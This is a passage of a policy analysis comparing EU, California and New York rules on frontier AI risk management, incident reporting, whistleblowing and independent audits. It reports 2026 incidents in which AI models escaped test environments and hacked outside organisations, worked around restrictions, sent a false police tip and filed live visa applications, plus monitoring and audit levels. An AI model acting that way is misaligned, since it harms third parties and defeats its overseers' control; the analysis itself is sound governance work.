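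| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk work and checking it, including through risk assessments | At least one executive who is not in charge of research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an internal audit function or equivalent, and outside help as appropriate |

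The third row would keep a chief risk officer from also running the team that builds the models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer fits this separation awkwardly because the officer both approves releases and oversees compliance with the company's policy, though another executive may hold the monitoring role. The board must also check whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power, which a risk team needs, for instance, to repeat a test it distrusts.

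Under the same commitment, companies agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples include pay and other incentives that don't reward excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys on whether staff feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. Because these are examples, a company that runs no survey has not necessarily broken the code. An official could still learn a good deal by asking a company for any survey results it has.

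### Serious incidents

Under Commitment 9, a signatory looks for incidents involving its models, investigates them and reports them to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline for the first report depends on the type of harm and runs from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger the duty to report.

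| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

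The shortest reporting deadlines are for harm that can spread, presumably because an early warning helps most in those cases. Companies have ten days to report a death, perhaps because it usually takes longer to establish whether a model contributed. While an incident is unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. It sends a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of the resolution.

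The code also requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and incident databases, because a company that never looked would seldom trigger the reporting deadlines. Signatories must also tell users and business customers how to report problems.

The last row of the table is much broader than the definitions of catastrophic risk in the American frontier AI laws. If the recruitment software ran on a signatory's model, and the model's part in rejecting disabled applicants breached EU equality law, the developer might have to report the incident within 15 days of finding out. The report would have to describe the harm and the people affected, but the developer would not have to tell those people, and the code gives them no compensation. The closest provision to a remedy is the code's definition of a "resolved" incident, which includes measures to rectify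 the harm "if possible".

### When outsiders must test a model

With two exceptions, signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model's systemic risks as part of the full assessment before release. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. They must be independent of the developer in their finances and management. The developer gives them the access, time and computing power they need, which can include access to a version of the model with few safeguards.

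The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier "reference model". The reference model must have either gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the Commission published the chapter. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that don't materially add to the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This would suit a cheaper version of an existing model. A new flagship will rarely qualify, since developers normally release flagships that can do more than their earlier models.

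The second exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must count the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is hard to avoid while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it also gives a developer in a hurry a reason not to search hard. The developer has to justify using the exception in its model report, so the AI Office can at least examine its reasons.

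After release, a signatory must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable models, again with an exception for similarly safe ones. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the legal safe harbour that researchers called for in 2024, but they cover only evaluators the company has selected. The evaluators test models and, unlike the auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose, don't examine how the company makes decisions.

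### Who signed, and what signing is worth

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the code's signatories, and Meta is the most prominent developer to refuse, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that signing helps a company show compliance only for the chapters it accepts. xAI therefore needs other evidence that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

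The European Commission says it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the code, which makes the Commission's demands more predictable and reduces paperwork. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine.

Meta still has all four duties under Article 55 and must show that its own methods meet them. According to the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories such as Meta can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Meta can argue that a different method, perhaps a cheaper one, is good enough, but the AI Office may disagree after Meta has released the model.

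Signing the code does not make each of its measures legally binding. To fine a signatory for missing the five-day deadline, the Commission would have to show that the company broke the Act itself, which only requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". But a company that had promised to report within five days would probably struggle to explain why three weeks was not undue delay.

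### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents and information (Article 91) and evaluate a model, including its source code, either itself or through independent experts (Article 92). It can also require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it (Article 93). A company can offer commitments to settle a concern about systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet at more than €9 billion. Withholding information or giving misleading answers can also lead to a fine. Companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

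The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and developers discuss how to improve risk assessment and safeguards. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice". The Office keeps its formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

Incidents at two developers tested this approach almost immediately. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was already in talks with both companies that day.

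The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed this first use of the powers and said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

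OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

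Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced a formal investigation or a fine against either company.

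In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified a legal difficulty for any such case. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers conclude that the incidents are outside the Commission's powers. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The lawyers' argument would be weaker for any model that was already on the market when it escaped.

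The code helps the Commission somewhat, because its signatories agreed to manage risk throughout a model's life, including during development, and to isolate models so that they can't copy themselves to outside systems. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act to activities it exempts. If the lawyers are right, the Act covers the release of a dangerous model but not an accident in the developer's laboratory.

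The Commission is also drafting procedural rules for fines. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, the draft would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. An investigation could therefore continue after the model it concerns has been replaced several times.

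### Too much work, or too little checking

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the Act requires. The text partly supports the complaint about uncertainty. Signatories must use "state-of-the-art" methods, which the code defines as going beyond best practice, and "appropriate" ones, which it defines by whether they achieve their purpose. Developers therefore can't be sure which tests an official will consider up to date next year.

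The experts who chaired the drafting also worry about burden, though for a different reason. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier. The chairs want the Commission to raise the threshold or add other criteria.

The burden is easier to defend for the largest developers. Many of the measures formalise work they already say they do, similarly safe models need much less of it, and smaller companies can submit shorter reports. Loose wording also lets a company adopt a better test without waiting for an amendment to the code. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, the AI Office chairs a taskforce, joined by most signatories, that is meant to promote a consistent reading of the code. Refusing to sign hardly makes the law clearer,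 since it leaves a company with only the few lines of Article 55. The dispute over laboratory accidents, which concerns the Act itself, is a better example of real uncertainty.

Critics on the other side doubt that the AI Office can check what companies tell it. Three AI policy organisations, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue in an open letter summarised by Uuk that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full powers, including fining developers and removing models from the market. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, Gao reports.

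The critics' best evidence is staffing. The unit with the new powers had 36 people in late July, according to The Next Web. If 5 to 15 companies have systemic-risk duties, that is about two to seven officials per company, even if they did nothing else. The code's chairs had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole, and Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

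When the powers took effect, Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office. The office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a scientific adviser from Oxford, and it has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A small team can do a lot if a false answer may cost a company billions. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the first year of proceedings brought no fines but led companies to take compliance more seriously. The team enforcing that law, however, had more staff and years of experience with competition cases.

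Fines deter developers from lying only if someone can detect the lies. The AI Office could detect them by using Article 92 to repeat a developer's tests on its model. The Commission says it has so far only sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's break-ins.

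## Incident reporting and whistleblower protection in California and New York

The break-in at Hugging Face, which the European Commission is questioning OpenAI about, was also an early test of SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. On that reading, OpenAI had no duty to tell the state that its models had attacked another company. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines an incident in almost the same way.

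Both laws rely on developers to disclose their own risks and failures. California also protects some employees who speak up when a developer doesn't.

### Who SB 53 covers and what they must publish

SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it omits, among other things, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a duty to be able to shut a model down completely, and penalties tied to the cost of computing power. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. The bill then passed 29 to 8 in the Senate and 59 to 7 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

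The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

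The safety framework that a large developer must publish and follow deals only with catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
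- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, its response to incidents, and the risks of using its own models internally. SB 53 sets no minimum for any of the ten. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

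When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it also publishes a transparency report. For a smaller developer, the report contains little more than the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

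Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This duty could matter more than the public reports, because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. But SB 53 doesn't define internal use, so it's unclear whether experiments like those that led to the Hugging Face break-in would count.

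Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The penalties apply to large developers that fail to publish or report what the law requires, mislead the public about their risks, or break their own frameworks. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue and far less for the biggest companies. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

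### How New York's law differs

Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by another law firm, says the amendments aligned several definitions with California's but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

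| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Developers covered | Frontier developers, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | A similar division, but only for models developed or operated in New York, and with an exemption for academic research |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
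| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Official summaries of incidents | Every year from 2027 | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | For some employees | None |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* is the source for the exemption, the narrower scope and the lack of whistleblower rules. It also reports that legislators lowered the originally proposed fines. An encyclopedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, is the source for the 24-hour deadline and the start of annual reports in 2028.

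The new office may turn out to be a bigger difference between the two states than the deadline. Large developers pay for its work and must file disclosure statements with it. It can also write rules, so New York may be able to ask for more detail without passing another law. California's Office of Emergency Services has no general power to write rules under SB 53, though it can make regulations that let developers report under an equivalent federal scheme instead.

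New York's 72-hour deadline was one of the most disputed points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. It runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, while California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Neither deadline starts when the incident occurs, so a developer with poor monitoring has more time after the incident to report it than one that notices at once.

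### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, a Claude model that Anthropic was testing submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police through a website about unsolved murders. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, and the tip had been marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

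SB 53 was already in force, but Anthropic had no duty under the RAISE Act because it had not yet taken effect. The two laws list essentially the same four types of "critical safety incident", and the tip does not seem to fit any of them.

| Type of incident | Does the false tip qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury | No. Nobody is known to have accessed the weights. |
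| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No. The tip came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | No. Anthropic may have lost control, which SB 53 does not define, but nobody is known to have been hurt. |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Very unlikely. The tip deceived the police, and one false tip is weak evidence of catastrophic risk. |

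Anthropic almost certainly had no duty to report the tip to California, and New York's law would not have required a report either. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models and may not have taken enough computing power to train to count as a frontier model, in which case neither law's reporting duty would apply.

The other uncertainty is whether the model hid anything from Anthropic. The company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that in most of the cases it disclosed, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. That is deception only if the model also concealed it. SB 53 excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it, but not during other tests. Deception that isn't excluded counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

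If the tip had qualified, Anthropic would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, a deadline that would have fallen in the first half of October. Telling the police would not have met this requirement. New York's law would have given Anthropic 72 hours to tell the Department of Financial Services. The published dates are too vague to show whether it told the police within 72 hours. Most of the delay came before Anthropic had noticed anything, and neither law limits how long a developer can take to discover an incident.

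The 24-hour rule would not have helped either. If detectives had believed the tip and sent armed officers to an innocent person's home, that would have been dangerous, but California's rule applies only once there is a critical safety incident, and three of the four types require that harm has already happened. A developer could therefore learn that its model had put someone in immediate danger and have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone until that person was hurt.

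### A wider federal definition, without a duty behind it

Federal guidance comes closer to covering cases like this. After Anthropic's disclosures in October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The next day, according to Hoefer, three federal agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents during training and testing.

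The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. According to Hoefer, another of Anthropic's cases fits this definition well. A model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form found the real one and filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department site in May and August. The false tip would probably fit too.

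The agencies also define near misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents, and ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, find root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), the three state laws require reports of certain incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. But the federal practices are not legally binding, and the legal force of the White House's demand is unclear.

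### Who can blow the whistle

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or retaliating against a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who noticed the miscounted refusals in the fictional biological test would probably qualify, but a salesperson who learned that a customer was attempting something dangerous probably would not. Contractors don't seem to be covered either.

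The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or a colleague in a covered role who has authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public. The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the incident reports. However, California's general whistleblower law would probably protect someone who reported a violation there.

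The general law also covers employees outside the safety teams, but only when they report a violation of law. SB 53 lets developers set their own limits on risk, and a development plan can be dangerous without breaking any rule. SB 53 protects employees who report such a plan only if they are covered employees.

SB 53 requires large developers to provide a channel through which covered employees can report anonymously, and a good-faith belief is enough to use it. The developer must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except with anyone accused in the report. SB 53 doesn't specify how to send monthly updates to someone the developer can't identify, so each developer has to work that out.

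An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against them, such as a dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees.

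*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. "Illusion" seems too strong for the safety staff who qualify, since the burden of proof favours them, but it is fairer for everyone else at the company. New York's final law has no whistleblower rules, but the omission may matter less than it appears because the state's general labour law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

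EU law protects more people. Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers staff in any role, as well as contractors, former employees, job applicants and shareholders. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, which is slower than California's monthly updates. Each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports. People can also go directly to an authority and, in some circumstances, to the public, for example if an earlier report led to no appropriate action or the public is in imminent danger.

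The directive is narrower in one respect, because it protects only reports of conduct that breaks EU law or defeats its purpose, while a covered employee in California can report a catastrophic danger that is legal. This could matter for accidents during testing, since lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such accidents. An employee who reasonably believed that the Act did would still have a good claim to protection.

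There seem to be no public cases of employees relying on SB 53's rules. Jacob Coxon and David Robinson publicly criticised Anthropic and OpenAI as they left, but SB 53 does not list public criticism as a form of disclosure. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year, starting in January 2027.

### What the first year produced

SB 53's most visible results so far are the documents developers have published in response, including OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and a separate set from Anthropic for California. Major developers had published such frameworks before, so the main change is that the state can now penalise a company for breaking one. The number of incidents developers have reported isn't public, because the reports are exempt from public records law and the first official summary isn't due until 2027.

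Most of what the public knows about incidents in 2026 came from elsewhere. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief, credits independent researchers, AI companies' disclosures, the companies whose systems the models broke into, and government evaluators. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but the EU's definition of an incident may have a gap like California's. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, "property" in the EU definition seems to cover only physical objects, although the Commission has tried to work around this in its guidelines.

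The most serious accusation against a developer is in a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

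No court has ruled on these allegations. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also said the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab has found.

The attorney general is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and is seeking $2,500 per violation, an injunction and the return of money that people lost. SB 53, which was written for frontier AI, has penalties up to 400 times as high, but claims under it depend on two points that don't matter under the older laws. OpenAI violated SB 53 by failing to report the break-in only if it was a reportable incident, and a breach of internal policies counts only if those policies are part of the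 published framework.

The state got the figure of 80 losses of control during an investigation in which it issued subpoenas. OpenAI may have reported some of them confidentially, but most of them probably hurt nobody and so would not have qualified as reportable incidents.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Supporters of SB 53 argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), calls this an "evidence dilemma", since governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure is supposed to supply the evidence for better rules later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes a similar case. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison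 of the California, New York and Illinois laws, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* adds that this approach ties rules to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones.

Critics reply that a company can satisfy SB 53 by promising very little. A developer can describe its approach by saying that it considers outside testing case by case, or by promising an outside test before every release. The first promise is hard to break, but with the second the developer risks a penalty every time it skips a test, so a careful lawyer would recommend the first. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their more ambitious promises out of the documents they wrote for regulators, which suggests that this incentive is real.

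No one routinely checks whether developers keep the promises they make. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that enforcement depends on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban gives companies a reason to be accurate, but enforcing it still requires someone to discover that a statement is false.

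The case for disclosure is reasonably strong for frameworks, because anyone can compare what developers promise and see when a framework is vague. It is much weaker for incidents. California would have learned little about the summer's break-ins from the reports SB 53 requires, because the reporting threshold excluded the best-known break-in. The evidence behind the state's current move towards stricter rules came mainly from voluntary disclosures, victims and subpoenas.

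The problem is mostly in the definition of an incident, which legislators could fix without giving up on disclosure. GovAI recommends covering near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, requiring independent investigations of the serious ones, and specifying what data developers must keep. It also recommends that developers plan how they will fix failures and that someone check that they do.

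If a single developer can lose control of its agents more than 80 times, though, an office that receives every near miss needs enough skilled staff to tell which ones matter. Singer and colleagues say California still has to decide how to triage incident reports, which companies to cover and how detailed frameworks should be. Some of the contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in these decisions, including the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

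Companies may also be less candid if a report can become evidence against them. Hoefer notes that a full account of what failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to other developers. SB 53 keeps reports from the public but lets officials pass them to other state agencies. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and honest reports. These would need careful design so that prompt reporting doesn't release a company from liability to the people it harmed.

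Some of California's rules may soon change. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face incident. In November, Newsom's administration recommended wider incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state instead of by companies, and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, Newsroom America reports in *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

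Congress could also override the state laws. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would displace the rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting in California, New York and Illinois. The bill includes federal duties on developers, but the version discussed in the commentary has no provision that would restore the state rules if a court struck those duties down.

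## The proposal for independent audits of frontier AI companies

California and New York require developers to publish their safety promises, but neither state requires an outsider to check them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that independent auditors do this through "frontier AI audits", which are external audits of a developer's safety and security. The auditors would have deep access to confidential information, under arrangements that keep it from leaking.

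Under the proposal, private firms and non-profits would audit frontier AI companies, because governments have trouble hiring enough specialists and keeping up with new models. Public authorities would set minimum rules for auditors and punish negligent ones, as they do in finance.

The paper appeared alongside a new institute, AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute). Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it on 15 January, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it a think tank trying to make outside auditing "effective and universal". AVERI aims to shape audits and doesn't perform them, so it won't compete for the auditing work it hopes to create. Some of the paper's co-authors might compete for that work, since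 they work for organisations that already test models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, The Decoder reports.

### Why audit the whole company

An auditor can be right about a product and still wrong about the company that makes it. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and versions with looser safeguards for particular customers. An auditor who examines only the best-known product may miss the most dangerous model.
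- A model can become riskier without any change to the model itself, for example when the developer gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter.
- Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as an agent that carries out a long series of steps.
- A company may protect its public product well and its model weights badly. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards. Thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier developers.

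The break-in at Hugging Face shows what product testing misses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a final model shortly before release could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo does external testing and has an interest in more of it, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

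Auditors would examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance. They need to know about the hardware because unaccounted-for computing power may have gone into an undisclosed training run. Governance covers who makes safety decisions, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff cut corners.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The frontier AI laws of California and New York do not cover the social harms. Brundage and colleagues exclude companies that only use or integrate other companies' models, so the audits would not cover the recruiter whose software rejected disabled applicants.

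### The four AI Assurance Levels

At higher AI Assurance Levels, the auditor sees more, stays longer and takes less on trust.

At level 1, limited assurance, the auditor examines one system, mostly through the interface that business customers use. The company also provides several versions of the model, lets the auditor switch safety filters on and off, and shows the model's written reasoning. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews key staff about who reports to whom. The auditor accepts most of the company's statements at face value, and some other professions wouldn't call this an audit. A good result means the auditor found no glaring problem, but it gives little information about the rest of the company.

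At level 2, moderate assurance, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. This evidence includes samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, past incidents and release decisions, and interviews with staff across several departments. The auditor also repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model being audited is the one customers are using. An audit at this level can expose carelessness, selective reporting of results, and policies that staff don't follow. It still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively lying.

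At level 3, high assurance, the auditor can examine any system, process or decision, and has full access to every model, including its weights. The auditor follows major training runs and releases as they happen, with automated monitoring in between. Someone other than the company has to pay for the audit. The audit should uncover most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, but a very sophisticated deception could still succeed, for instance if the company had tampered with the monitoring.

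Level 4, very high assurance, is for cases where the auditor must assume the company may be cheating. Several independent teams inspect buildings at short notice, test samples of chips for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from arms control and think it may one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
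|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with large investments soon |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with large investments soon |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because it is the best that evaluators have managed so far, which shows it is achievable. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, whose systems have new abilities that nobody yet understands well. One possible definition of this group is companies that, in the past year, had a system within three months of the state of the art. They do not recommend higher levels in the near term because more assurance costs more and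 the two highest levels still need technical research.

Their cost estimates are very uncertain, but price alone shouldn't deter a developer with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

### One claim at three levels

Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives an amateur no meaningful help in breaking into a company's network. It gave the model 50 hacking tasks and had decided beforehand that solving 10 or more would count as meaningful help. The model solved 4. (The case and its numbers are fictional.)

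Suppose a level 1 auditor has three weeks to test a model. The auditor switches off the filters and gives the model 40 tasks, of which it solves 3. The report states that three weeks of testing produced no evidence of meaningful help. It must also state that the auditor relied on the developer's word about which version would be sold.

A level 2 auditor spends five months on the same claim, reads the test logs and finds that the developer ran its test twice. The model solved 4 tasks in the first run, with one hour per task, and 13 in the second, with ten hours per task. The developer reported only the first run. The auditor repeats some of the longer tests and gets similar results, so the claim is false as worded.

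Companies can normally fix problems before an auditor publishes its findings. This developer strengthens its filters and narrows its claim to cover only the product with safeguards on. The auditor attacks the new filters, gets useful help on only 1 of the 50 tasks, and confirms the narrower claim.

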